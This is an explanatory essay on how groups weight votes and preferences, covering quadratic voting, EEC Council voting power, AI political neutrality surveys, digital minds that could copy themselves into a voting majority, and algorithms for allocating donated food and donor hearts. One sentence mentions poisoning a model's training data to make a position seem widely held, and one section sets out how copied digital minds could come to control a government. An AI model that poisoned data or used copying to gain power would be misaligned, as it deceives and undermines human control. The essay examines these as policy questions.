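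Under quadratic voting, v votes cost v², so someone who already has v votes pays about 2v for the next one. If winning is worth u to her and she thinks one more vote will change the result with probability p, she stops buying when 2v = pu, so she buys pu/2 votes. If everyone has the same p, they all buy votes in proportion to what winning is worth to them. At a fixed price per vote, she would buy either none or as many as she could afford. Lalley and Weyl's *Quadratic voting* states that only a quadratic price produces this proportionality, provided that people value votes in proportion to how much they value changing the outcome. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) notes that the result assumes that voters agree about p. A voter who wrongly thinks the race is close will buy too many votes.

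Charging for votes discourages people from exaggerating their stakes. If people simply reported their stakes, Z could change the policy from B to E by claiming that hers were six times as high as anyone else's, even if they were no higher. But a rich voter could save money by paying others to buy votes for her, because ten votes cost one person $100, while two people who buy five each pay only $50 in total.

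Money is also a poor measure of stakes. Suppose each homeowner in the housing example buys one vote for $1. Each renter has a hundred times as much at stake and so should buy 100 votes, for $10,000. If each renter can afford only $64, they get eight votes each and lose 90 to 80. Flanigan and colleagues warn that selling votes would understate the stakes of poorer people for this reason.

One remedy is to give everyone the same number of credits that are good only for voting. But if there is only one issue, people have no reason to save any, so everyone buys the same number of votes. How people spend their credits reflects their stakes only if they can also spend them on other issues. Flanigan and colleagues study a scheme in which each voter spreads her influence over several elections, and the squares of her weights can add up to no more than 1. A voter who wants to do as well as she can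 will weight each election in proportion to her stakes in it.

Suppose the city votes on housing and road repairs together. The repairs matter ten times as much as housing to the homeowners and hardly at all to the renters. Each renter puts a weight of almost 1 on housing, and each homeowner puts about 0.1 on it, so the renters win the housing vote by about 10.0 to 9.0. If the repairs matter only five times as much as housing to the homeowners, each of them puts about 0.2 on housing, and the renters lose by 17.7 to 10. Nobody has to measure anyone's stakes, but whoever chooses the other item on the ballot can decide the result. Flanigan and colleagues recommend choosing issues that give everyone similar total stakes, which again requires someone to have a rough idea of those stakes.

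### Do strong moral views count as a stake?

Quadratic voting measures how much people will pay to win. Someone outraged by her neighbours' private lives can buy votes against them, just as a renter can buy votes for a home. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal gives her no extra votes for her outrage, because outrage doesn't show that the neighbours' behaviour affects her interests.

But excluding moral views isn't neutral either. If a town votes on banning meat and only personal interests count, farmers and people who enjoy steak get votes, while a vegetarian who objects to killing animals gets hardly any. Yet counting her conviction as a stake would give people more say over how others live the more they cared about it. Angell and Huseby assume that some moral filter will remove offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others, but meat-eaters and vegetarians would disagree about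 which interests it should remove.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that those who can't represent themselves should have trustees, chosen for being likely to take proper account of their interests, and they mention that animals could be included. The vegetarian might instead cast votes on behalf of the animals, in proportion to what the animals stand to lose. But she and her neighbours disagree about how much an animal's death matters, and the town would have to settle that before it could count the votes.

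When none of the voters has much to gain or lose in a dispute, proportionality gives them roughly equal votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recognise an interest in being treated as an autonomous moral agent, and Angell and Huseby add that taking part in the state's decisions can be one of a person's own projects. These interests seem about equal for most citizens. If they are all that the voters have at stake in a debate about prison sentences, each voter should have about the same weight. The prisoners have much more at stake, so they should have more weight, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it is usually wrong to deny prisoners the vote.

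### When nobody can measure the stakes

*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) supports weighting by stakes but lists several unsettled problems. Stakes may have several dimensions with no common unit, people may misreport them, and the decision itself may change them. Measuring stakes in money can leave out dignity, rights and irreversible harm. If some rights shouldn't be traded for other benefits, decision-makers have to remove the options that violate them before adding up the stakes. Otherwise, many small benefits could outweigh a serious wrong. Farzulla recommends trying every plausible scale and reporting whether the result changes. In the housing vote, every ratio above nine gives the same answer. In the office, plausible weights for Z give three different answers, so the office should admit that its measurements don't settle the matter.

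If a decision requires unanimous consent, as it does under Farzulla's own axiom, the size of each person's stake stops mattering. Everyone with any stake has a veto, so a homeowner who might lose a little sunlight can block approval of the flats as easily as a renter can block their rejection.

Some people object to unequal votes even if each person's stakes are measured well. The philosopher Niko Kolodny holds that a procedure that gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal say, because people with fewer votes seem to rank below the others. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* argues that weights based on stakes need not have this effect. That is plausible when the weights change from one decision to the next, so that the person with ten votes on housing has one on parking, but less so if the same people get more votes every time.

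There is a little evidence about whether voters would accept such schemes. Dimdins, Montgomery and Norell (2011), in *Egalitarian vs. proportional voting in various contexts*, asked 30 students in Stockholm to vote on ten local issues under three systems, two of which let them move votes to the issues they cared about. The students rated all three about equally fair. Later, they rated how well each set of results reflected their opinions, without knowing which system had produced it. The two flexible systems scored 7.04 and 6.89 out of 10, compared with 6.46 for one vote per issue. The sample was small, and the winning side on each issue was the same under all three systems. In a second experiment, 102 students in Latvia judged schemes that gave some residents more votes on a building project, and they liked these schemes better when they knew more about what each group had at stake.

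In *Proportionality in its place*, Tanasoca (2025) considers keeping votes equal but having each citizen weigh everyone's claims by their stakes before voting. This avoids unequal ballots and official measurements of stakes, but it depends on goodwill. In the housing example, 41 of the 90 homeowners would have to vote against their own interests.

Equal weights are a good fallback when nobody can tell whose stakes are higher, because if each person's expected stake is the same, the option with more supporters also has the higher expected total stake. This no longer holds when people's stakes are connected to the side they take. The renters want the flats because they may lose their homes, so anyone who knows why people are voting as they do knows something about their stakes. Using equal votes because the exact ratio of stakes is uncertain would mean treating that ratio as 1, which is almost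 certainly further from the truth than a rough guess of 20.

The case for equal votes is stronger when the measurements are contestable and decide the outcome, as they do for Z, and especially when the person making them cares about the result. The office may be able to avoid some of the problem by splitting decisions into parts. Z can choose how the assistant reads messages aloud, since this hardly affects anyone else, and the ten can then vote as equals on the rest. The city can't do the same with the flats, because the buildings that house the renters are the ones the homeowners object to.

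## Six states in 1958, and minds that can be copied: what counts as one

A group that gives everyone an equal vote doesn't have to measure stakes, but someone still has to decide who or what gets a vote. A union of countries can give one vote to each state or one to each citizen. The six founders of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, chose something in between. Their *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, signed in Rome in 1957, set up a Council of Ministers with one member from each government. Most Council decisions needed a qualified majority. In those decisions, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes.

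### A vote that could never matter

A proposal needed 12 votes to pass, so Luxembourg's single vote could change the result only if the other five states cast exactly 11 in favour. Those states held 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 votes. Because these numbers are all even, no combination of them adds up to 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

Luxembourg had about 6% of the votes and about 0.2% of the Community's population, so its citizens were heavily over-represented by voting weight. Yet its vote could never change the result on a Commission proposal. The Penrose-Banzhaf index, a common measure of voting power, counts how often a voter is decisive. For any one state, the other five can vote yes or no in 32 ways, and the table shows in how many of these that state's vote decides the result.

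| Rule | Germany, France, Italy | Netherlands, Belgium | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, four of six needed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weighted votes, 12 of 17 needed | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Weighted votes, 12 of 17 from at least four states | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Germany had twice as many votes as the Netherlands but was decisive only 10 times to the Netherlands' 6. The gap between weight and power can also favour small voters. If three delegates hold 49%, 46% and 5% of the votes and a simple majority decides, any two of them can win together, so all three have the same power.

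*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) argues that textbooks exaggerate Luxembourg's weakness. The rule in the table's third row applied whenever the treaty didn't require a Commission proposal. Under that rule, Germany, France and Italy together had enough votes but needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. Every state also had a veto until the end of 1965. A veto scores low on the index because it changes the result only when the other five states are all in favour, which the index counts as one case in 32. Governments that negotiate before they vote probably agree much more often than that.

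Luxembourg could also gain power by joining a bloc. If the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg first voted among themselves, with two of the three deciding, and then cast their five votes together, each country would be decisive in 6 of the 32 cases. The Netherlands and Belgium would be no worse off than when they voted separately. The three countries had a long economic partnership, so such a bloc is plausible, but *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* assumes it instead of showing from voting records that it existed. The paper also uses a measure that credits countries for the links through which coalitions form, which gives Luxembourg about 10% of the power. This is weaker evidence, because a voter with links to everyone gets a positive score even if its vote never matters.

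When Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom joined in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell but its power rose. Under the amended *Treaty Establishing the European Economic Community*, it had 2 votes out of 58, or about 3%, and a Commission proposal needed 41 to pass. The four largest states had 40 votes between them, so Luxembourg's votes could now be enough to pass a proposal they supported.

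### Equal states, equal citizens, equal influence

One vote per state gives a citizen of Luxembourg far more weight than a citizen of Germany. Votes in proportion to population would remove this difference, but they can leave small states powerless. In 1958 the three large states had roughly 45 to 55 million people each, the Netherlands 11 million, Belgium 9 million and Luxembourg 0.3 million. With proportional votes and a simple majority, any two of the large states could have outvoted the other four, so the three small states would never have been decisive.

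A designer could instead try to give every citizen the same influence on the final decision. Lionel Penrose worked out what this requires in 1946. A citizen's vote decides her country's position only if the other voters there are tied. Penrose assumed that each citizen is equally likely to favour yes or no, independently of everyone else. The chance of a tie is then about 8% with 100 other voters and about 4% with 400. So a citizen of a country four times as large is half as likely to be decisive at home, and her representative has to be decisive twice as often to make up for it. A country's power should therefore grow with the square root of its population.

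Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, ask whether this still holds when the choice is a point on a scale, such as a tax rate. In their model, each representative takes the position of her country's median citizen, and the assembly adopts the position of its weighted median member. A citizen's chance of being her country's median is one divided by its population, so people in a country four times as large are now at a fourfold disadvantage. But the larger country's median varies less, which makes its representative twice as likely to be in the middle of the assembly. Giving her twice the votes offsets the remaining factor of two, so the result is again a square-root rule.

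This depends on citizens of the same country being no more alike in their opinions than citizens of different countries. Suppose opinions have a variance of σ² within each country, and the countries also differ from one another with a variance of τ². For normally distributed opinions and a large number of countries, the fair ratio between the votes of country i and those of country j is

(nᵢ / nⱼ) × √[(πσ²/2nᵢ + τ²) / (πσ²/2nⱼ + τ²)]

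where nᵢ and nⱼ are their populations. If τ² is zero, this is the square root of nᵢ/nⱼ, so a country of four million gets twice the votes of a country of one million. If τ² is a millionth of σ², it should get about 2.9 times the votes, and if τ² is a hundred-thousandth of σ², about 3.8 times. Averaging over millions of people removes almost all individual variation, so even a slight difference between countries determines where their medians lie. The larger country's representative then has no advantage in being central, and votes should be nearly proportional to population.

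Kurz and colleagues do not recommend either rule for the European Union, but they warn that the square-root rule needs special justification because such small differences overturn it. They suggest a union might use different weights for different subjects. Opinion on fisheries is likely to divide along borders, since some countries have more coast than others, while opinion on competition policy may divide people in much the same way in every country.

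Their results hold only approximately for a real assembly and are a poor guide for a very small one. With two countries, one twenty times as large as the other, the larger either decides everything or has no more say than the smaller. Even with six states, though, the choice of unit makes a large difference. The founders gave Germany four times as many votes as Luxembourg. It would have had the same number if states were equal, about 13 times as many under the square-root rule, and more than 150 times as many in proportion to population.

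A developer faces the same choice when it surveys people in fifty countries about how an AI system should behave and then combines the national results. Weighting each country equally would favour people in small countries, and the fair correction depends on how closely people's opinions track their nationality.

### Equal approval from each side

Another possible unit is the side in a political dispute. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes judging answers to controversial questions by *maximum equal approval*. People on each side say whether an answer fairly includes their view among others. The best answer has the same approval rate on every side, and that rate is as high as possible. Stray bases the idea on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors look for a text that all the main parties to a dispute accept as a fair account of their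 views.

Suppose 80 of 100 people are on one side of a dispute and 20 are on the other. Answer P is approved by 90% of the larger side and 10% of the smaller, or 74 people in all. Answer Q is approved by 60% of each side, or 60 people in all. Counting persons equally favours P, while maximum equal approval favours Q. One person who changes her mind moves the approval rate by 5 percentage points on the smaller side but by only 1.25 on the larger, so in this comparison a member of the minority counts four times as much as a member of the majority.

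This is easier to defend than giving the minority four times the votes on a law. The survey asks whether an answer describes people's views fairly, and a view held by 20 people needs as accurate a description as one held by 80. Stray accepts that the sides may differ in size and that his standard favours minorities. He justifies it by the equal dignity of the people who hold the opinions. But equal dignity alone seems to support counting people rather than sides just as well, so the need for accurate description is the stronger argument. That argument is weaker when an answer has to be short, because giving one side more space then leaves less for the other.

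The standard also needs clarification. Suppose 85% of the larger side and 65% of the smaller approve of answer R. Both rates are higher than for Q, but they are unequal. If the standard strictly requires equal rates, the system has to give an answer that both sides consider less fair. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which would favour R because both sides reach at least 65%. This second version applies maximin to sides, and it seems clearly better.

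Somebody must also decide how many sides there are. Splitting the larger side into two groups with identical opinions changes nothing, because their approval rates stay the same. The standard is more robust here than one vote per group, which gives eight institutions on a list of ten stakeholders 80% of the weight. But splitting off people who think differently can change a lot. Suppose 2 of the 20 people in the minority reject almost any text except their own. As part of the minority, they hardly affect its approval rate. If they count as a separate side, any text they both reject has an approval rate of zero on that side. The best answer may then be one that both of them accept but only 30% of each other side does, half the approval those sides give answer Q.

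Stray would include a position if many people hold it or if it has consequences for many people. He thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. Software can look for groups in the data, as the online platform Pol.is does when it clusters participants by their opinions. But someone still has to choose how finely to divide the participants and which clusters are too small to include. Stray thinks this may be the hardest part of his proposal. He also warns that someone could poison a model's training data to make a position seem more widely held than it is.

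Online consultations have a similar weakness. If a developer asks the public how its model should behave and counts each account once, a person with 500 accounts has 500 votes. The accounts have no interests of their own, so the right unit is clearly the person behind them. Counting each person once requires checking identities, which may deter people who don't want a company to know their political views.

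### When a voter can make more voters

The problem is harder if the duplicates matter morally themselves. The forum post *Ideas wanted* asked what would happen to "one person, one vote" if a person could be copied again and again. The philosophers Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider machine minds with conscious experiences, desires and the capacity to reason. Nobody knows whether anyone will build such minds, but if they do, the argument about votes has only a few steps:

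1. Two minds with the same functions and the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.
2. Some digital minds would therefore have at least the status of human beings, and democratic principles would entitle them to equal votes.
3. Software is quick and cheap to copy, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans by a wide margin.
4. They would then control the government, including taxes, welfare payments and property law.

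Parents with many children also add voters, but a child takes many years to reach voting age and may then disagree with her parents. The maker of a digital mind could copy one whose opinions are already known. If a town divides 600 to 400, a member of the minority needs only 201 copies of a mind that agrees with her to win by 601 to 600. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) concludes that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

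The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes the original paper for conflating two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. A single mind might get far more well-being from a given amount of resources than any human could, or there might be a great many minds. The difference matters for voting because a single mind with enormous interests could outvote a city if votes were proportional to stakes, but with equal votes it would have only one, and control would come only from numbers.

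### Sharing one vote among the copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Someone who made nine copies would have a tenth of a vote, and so would each copy, so people couldn't gain voting power by copying themselves.

The rule also has drawbacks. After twenty years, the ten may have different jobs, friends and political views. Each is then a separate person with a tenth of her neighbour's vote, because of something that happened before she existed. If a thief copied someone, she would lose most of her own vote. The rule would also need to cover deletion. If a deleted copy's share went back to the others, each of them would gain power when another died.

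Sharing works only if officials can trace each mind to an original. A company could build a thousand new minds that are copies of nobody, and it has no vote of its own to divide among them. It could also alter each copy enough to make its origin disputable. Officials would have to decide how different two minds must be to count as two, which would be at least as contentious as deciding how many sides a political dispute has.

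Whether one vote for ten copies is fair also depends on what the vote is for. If voters are judging what is true or right, recent copies add little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem applies only when voters judge independently. If two of three voters are copies who always agree, the majority opinion is always theirs and is no more likely to be right than one copy alone, so treating the copies as one voter loses nothing. But if votes protect interests, ten minds that can suffer have ten times as much to protect as one. Bostrom and Shulman hold that even running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. A tenth of a vote each would protect such copies poorly, so they would need rights that a majority can't take away.

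### Limiting how many copies people make

The other remedy keeps votes equal and restricts copying. Shulman and Bostrom test it by imagining that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect societies would then limit reproduction, perhaps by setting quotas or requiring parents to deposit enough money to support each child. If such limits would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

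A deposit lets rich people create more voters than poor people can. An equal quota avoids this, but it may only delay a large increase in voters. If every mind, including every copy, could make one copy a year, 1,000 minds would become more than a million in ten years. A quota that kept numbers down would have to be far stricter, and it would restrict a freedom that most people consider basic.

Enforcement would also be intrusive, because anyone with enough hardware could make copies at home. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could examine a computer, report only whether a crime had taken place, and erase its memory of everything else. This might protect privacy if people could verify how the inspector worked, but they would have to trust whoever ran it.

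Some people would make illegal copies anyway. Bostrom and Shulman would allow limits on the political power of these copies, to reduce the incentive to make them. The copies would then bear part of the penalty for what their makers did. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* thought licensing could end only in a disenfranchised majority of unlicensed copies or, if every copy had full rights, in an illegal underworld that the government brutally repressed. That probably overstates the case, since a state might prevent most illegal copying. But treating illegal copies better would still give people more reason to make them.

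Shulman and Bostrom also discuss designing new minds to support the existing rights of humans. Digital minds could then form a majority without threatening anyone. Votes would seem to remain equal, though the designers would have decided in advance how the new minds would vote. Parents also try to pass on their values, but they have much less control over the outcome. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that engineering a mind to consent may be objectionable.

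*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticises the later proposals as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they were a declaration of human rights adapted to beings it may not fit. The choice of unit gives this criticism some support. Digital minds might run at different speeds, so one could live through a thousand years between elections while another lives through four. One vote per mind, one vote per year of experience and one vote per original would all be forms of equal weighting, but they would put different minds in power.

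Sharing a vote is most reasonable for recent copies that still think alike. Of the two remedies, only limits on production cover minds built from scratch. A society would probably need some of both, and would have to adopt them before copying became common, because a majority of copies could vote to repeal them.

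## Two allocation algorithms: donated food and donor hearts

In most organisations nobody can copy a voter, and a designer who doesn't know how much weight people should have can ask them. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues did this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on food close to its expiry date. When a shop or other donor calls, a dispatcher picks a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

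The charity wanted an algorithm that would save its dispatchers work and spread the food more fairly. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient keeps drives short but favours wealthier neighbourhoods. Sending it to poorer neighbourhoods can mean longer drives, and it is harder to find volunteers for those. The staff weren't sure how to balance fairness against shorter drives, so they were open to letting the people involved help decide.

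### Models that vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) had already let models vote on people's behalf in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, which applied the idea to self-driving cars. They used 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, who had judged whom a car with failed brakes should spare. They learned a model of each visitor's preferences, merged these into one model of society's preferences, and applied an anonymous voting rule to the result, so every visitor counted equally. There was no obvious way to weight more than a million strangers differently.

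In Pittsburgh the participants knew one another's roles. They built 23 models: three for the employees who oversaw the matching, eight for recipient organisations, six for volunteers and six for donors. A married couple shared one of the volunteer models. The work took a year and had four steps:

1. Lee and colleagues chose eight factors that people had named in earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate around the recipient, and how long ago the recipient last got a donation.
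2. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and said which should get the food. Software then worked out how much weight that person seemed to give each factor.
3. Participants who wanted to go further wrote their own scoring rules. They then compared both models as graphs and chose the one that better matched their views. Of the 15 who got this far, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.
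4. For each new donation, every model ranks all the available recipients, and a Borda count adds up points based on the rankings.

A dispatcher sees the twelve highest-scoring recipients, along with each group's average ranking of them, and makes the final choice. Almost all participants liked having a person in charge. This arrangement also gives the staff more influence than the weight of their models alone would.

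The third step shows that a person can hold conflicting views, and giving everyone one vote doesn't settle which view the vote should reflect. When an employee compared pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and her answers favoured short drives. When she wrote rules, she favoured poor neighbourhoods. She decided that the learned model was more realistic and used it for her vote. Another participant trusted only the rules he had written, although the learned model predicted 90% of his later answers and his rules predicted 76%.

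### Staff 46%, donors 11%

Lee and colleagues asked the participants whether every group's opinion should have the same weight. They explained the Borda count without using the words "democratic" or "equal", to avoid suggesting an answer. All but one participant thought a group's weight should depend on its role. The table shows the average weights the participants proposed, the resulting weight of each model, and the weight each group would have had with one vote per model.

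| Group | Models | Weight participants chose | Weight per model | Group's weight with one vote per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% | 13% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% | 35% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% | 26% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% | 26% |

An employee's model therefore counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's and eight times as much as a donor's. This ranking had broad support across the groups. Of the 15 participants whose answers Lee and colleagues report, 13 gave the staff the most weight, and 14, including the donors themselves, put donors last or tied for last.

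The participants based the weights mostly on knowledge and responsibility. The staff run the operation and know the whole system. Volunteers meet both donors and recipients. Donors have no further role once the food leaves their doors. Recipient organisations got their weight because a donation is useless if they won't accept it.

Need hardly appears among these reasons, although it was central to the models. Participants thought that food should go to poorer neighbourhoods, but they didn't conclude that those neighbourhoods should have more votes. Under a rule that gives people votes in proportion to their stakes, the people who eat the food would probably have had the most votes, but they had no models. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally don't know how food rescue works and that the charity, for privacy reasons, had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient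 organisations spoke for them instead. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients in a later version.

Knowledge is a good reason to trust someone about facts, such as how hard it is to find a driver for a forty-minute trip, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much extra driving is worthwhile to reach a poorer neighbourhood, which is largely a question of values. The staff also wrongly assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. Some did, but the volunteers' models varied, and at least one gave travel time and the recipients' needs equal weight. An employee who saw this wondered whether she had been hearing only from the volunteers who complained. Perhaps partly because of this mistake, the staff's own models, which held 46% of the vote, gave travel time far more weight than most other factors. Showing people each other's models may be a better way to use what they know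 than giving the experts more votes.

### What happened to the food

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with the ones dispatchers had made. They measured inequality between recipient organisations with the Gini index, which is 0 if all get the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
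|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share going to the half of organisations with the fewest donations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random would have been even more equal, with a Gini index of 32, but it would not have favoured poorer areas. The algorithm did better than the dispatchers on both fairness and distance, so these two goals conflicted less in practice than the charity had feared.

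These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the weights, because Lee and colleagues didn't run the algorithm with equal ones. Equal weights would probably have helped too, since all the groups had distance among their top three factors and favoured recipients in greater need. Much of the gain may also have come from the software checking every eligible organisation each time, whereas dispatchers tended to think of organisations they had recently sent food to.

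The evidence on perceived fairness comes from interviews. All participants said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and made them trust it and the charity more. An employee of one recipient said it would be fair only "if you took the average of everybody", which is not quite what the weighted count did. The study had no comparison group, and the people who stayed to the end had spent hours on the project and got to know the researchers. One donor said that knowing them was part of why he trusted the result. Three participants also had trouble thinking of any alternative to the Borda count, so their approval of it is weak evidence.

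One volunteer objected when she found that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair, because everyone had helped to build it, but she trusted the charity less. The weights given to each group's votes matter most to someone like her, whose group disagreed with the group that had the most votes.

### Working out weights from decisions

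Lee and colleagues planned to try the algorithm in daily use as their next step. Their participants' models have also been useful for a different question: whether an outsider can tell how much weight a decision-maker gives each person by looking at her decisions. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study this for decision-makers who rank options by a formula of the form

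(w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p)

where the u's are people's utilities for an option and the w's are their weights, which add up to 1. With equal weights, this ranks options just as the rules with the parameter α did for the office assistant, with p equal to 1 − α. A lower p therefore means more concern about inequality, from the sum at p = 1 to maximin as p falls without limit.

A single decision can't show whether an official gives people unequal weight or is concerned about inequality. Suppose she prefers an option worth 1 to both Ann and Bob over one worth 3 to Ann and 0 to Bob. She may weight them equally and want to protect whoever is worse off. Or she may be adding up utilities and giving Bob more than two thirds of the weight. We can distinguish these explanations by looking at a second decision. If she would also prefer the first option to one worth 0 to Ann and 3 to Bob, she isn't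 simply favouring Bob.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that if the weights are known, for example because everyone has an equal say, the number of comparisons an outsider needs to learn p grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If the weights are unknown, it grows slightly faster than the number of people. Assuming equal weights therefore makes p much easier to learn, but if the assumption is false, the outsider may mistake favouritism for a view about inequality.

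To test their method, they took the utilities of 18 of the Pittsburgh participants for hundreds of recipient organisations. They picked a value of p and a random set of weights, used these to simulate a decision-maker's judgements, and added errors. Their algorithm then estimated the weights, and its estimates came closer to the true weights as the number of judgements rose and the errors shrank. The value of p was harder to recover from comparisons between options than from numerical scores.

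This shows that the weights can be recovered if the decision-maker follows such a formula. Pardeshi and colleagues didn't apply the method to the charity's real decisions, and those decisions might have been misleading because the dispatchers sent most of the food to a fifth of the organisations out of habit and convenience. Weights that fit those choices would not show whom the dispatchers thought deserved a bigger say. Even accurate weights would only describe what a decision-maker does, but they could help a group that thinks it treats everyone equally check whether it does.

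### Twenty-six people and six goals for donor hearts

The United States is considering allocating donor hearts by a score similar to the one it already uses for lungs, which adds up a patient's characteristics, such as medical urgency and distance from the donor. To set the weights in such scores, officials invite anyone interested to say which of two characteristics matters more.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, think this is the wrong question because people may know what they want a transplant system to achieve without knowing which scoring rule would achieve it. They asked people to compare results for the whole system, then used software to find a policy that produces the results people want. In one comparison, the second option would prevent 692 deaths a year on the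 waiting list and add 0.7 years of life per donor heart, but 55 fewer patients from disadvantaged communities would get a transplant.

The survey went to members of academic communities, and 26 people completed it. They answered about 40 questions each on average, and software estimated how much weight each person gave to six goals. The averages were:

| Goal | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
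| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival on the waiting list for a year | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for patients who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Short transport distance | 0.04 | 0.04 |

On average, the estimated weights correctly predicted 76% of each person's answers to ten further questions. The weights are therefore useful, but they are far from a perfect account of anyone's views.

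The respondents disagreed a good deal. For hard-to-match patients, the standard deviation is larger than the mean of 0.10. A few people must therefore have cared about these patients much more than the others did, and the mean may describe almost nobody's view.

Zilberstein and colleagues used the averages to design a policy and tested it in a simulation based on real transplant records from 2019. They scored each policy by how close it came to the best result possible with perfect knowledge of the future. The current policy reached 66%, a policy that only maximised years of life gained reached 92%, and theirs reached 95%. Its main advantage over the years-of-life policy was that more patients from disadvantaged communities got a transplant (66.2% instead of 60.8%).

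The 95% comes from scoring the policy against the same average preferences it was designed to satisfy, so it shows that the policy serves those preferences well, but not that they are the right ones to serve. A sample of 26 people from academic communities can't represent heart patients, donors' families or surgeons. Zilberstein and colleagues compare the number of responses to the number of large transplant centres in the country, but a similar number doesn't make the respondents similar to the people who run those centres.

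### An average needs a scale

The plain average counted each respondent equally. Zilberstein and colleagues call this one of many possible ways to combine preferences, and note that it requires putting everyone's weights on a common scale. Weights, like utilities, can all be multiplied by ten without changing a person's choices. The researchers therefore have to decide how large each person's weights should be in total before averaging them, and there is more than one reasonable way to do this.

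Suppose there are two goals, survival and fairness. One respondent cares only about survival, with weights (1, 0). Another has weights (0.6, 0.8), so she cares somewhat more about fairness than survival. Each set of weights has length 1, meaning the squares of the weights add up to 1. The average of the two sets is (0.8, 0.4), which makes survival twice as important as fairness.

The researchers could instead make each person's weights add up to 1. The first respondent's weights stay the same, while the second's become about (0.43, 0.57). The average is then about (0.71, 0.29), which makes survival 2.5 times as important as fairness. If they made each person's largest weight equal to 1, survival would be 1.75 times as important as fairness.

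| Scaling | First respondent | Second respondent | Average | Survival to fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares add up to 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.4) | 2 to 1 |
| Weights add up to 1 | (1, 0) | (0.43, 0.57) | (0.71, 0.29) | 2.5 to 1 |
| Largest weight is 1 | (1, 0) | (0.75, 1) | (0.875, 0.5) | 1.75 to 1 |

This can change the decision. A policy that gives up 1 unit of survival for 2.2 units of fairness is an improvement if survival is twice as important as fairness, but makes things worse if survival is 2.5 times as important. Both respondents have the same views throughout, and both count equally in every average.

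The results differ because setting the length to one gives a larger total weight to people who care about several goals. The second respondent's weights add up to 1.4, while the first's add up to 1. If someone cares equally about all six goals, her weights add up to about 2.45, against 1 for someone who cares about a single goal. Her influence relative to that person's is therefore almost 2.5 times what it would be if everyone's weights added up to 1.

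Neither scale is obviously neutral. Making the weights add up to 1 gives everyone the same amount of concern to distribute, which is easy to explain to the public. Setting the length of each person's weight vector to 1 has mathematical advantages for the survey software. It is probably best to compute the average both ways and see whether the recommended policy changes. If it does, someone has to defend the choice of scale.

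The food charity avoided this problem by using rankings, but rankings don't show how strongly people feel. A donor who barely cares which of two pantries gets the bread affects the result as much as one who is sure that the first pantry will otherwise run out.

### Voting on the weights

The heart survey gave all 26 respondents equal weight without asking them about it. The charity's participants chose unequal weights, but Lee and colleagues calculated those weights by averaging everyone's answers, with each participant counted equally. The same regress occurs in a deliberative council whose members vote as equals on the weights.

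The result of this earlier vote also depends on who takes part. When the charity's models vote on donations, a group's size doesn't affect its influence because its members share a fixed total, but when participants propose weights, each person counts once, so a larger group has more influence on the average. Suppose nine donors think donors should have 40% of the weight, and one employee thinks they should have 10%. The average is 37% if each person counts once and 25% if each group counts once.

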